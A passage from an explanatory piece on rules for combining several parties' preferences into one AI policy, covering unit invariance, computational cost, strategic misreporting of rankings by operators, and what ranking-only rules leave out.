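The first two rules depend on the units of each party's reward, so a test with deliberately mismatched units was bound to put them at a disadvantage. The experiment did not include the Nash rule with a fallback or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which are also unaffected by units. It therefore supports removing the influence of units, but not discarding all information except the rankings.

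Computation also limits these methods. Finding a policy that is optimal for as many parties as possible is hard even to approximate in the worst case. Each rule took less than ten minutes on the warehouse models, which had 243 states. But Alamdari and colleagues write that scaling beyond thousands of parties, states or actions will require better algorithms.

### What a ranking leaves out

With rules like these, the operator can no longer obtain Q by claiming a logarithmic scale, but it can still misreport its ranking or its limit. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every reasonable voting method sometimes lets someone gain by misreporting a ranking, and Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for theirs. They add that lying becomes harder if the system infers a party's preferences from its behaviour, because the party would have to act out the false preferences.

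A rule that uses only rankings loses information about how strongly each party prefers one option to another. The hospital ranks P first, R second and Q third whether Q's outage risk is 0.031 or 0.099. At 0.031, Q is almost as safe for the hospital as R, and at 0.099 it is barely better than the fallback, but the rule treats the two cases alike.
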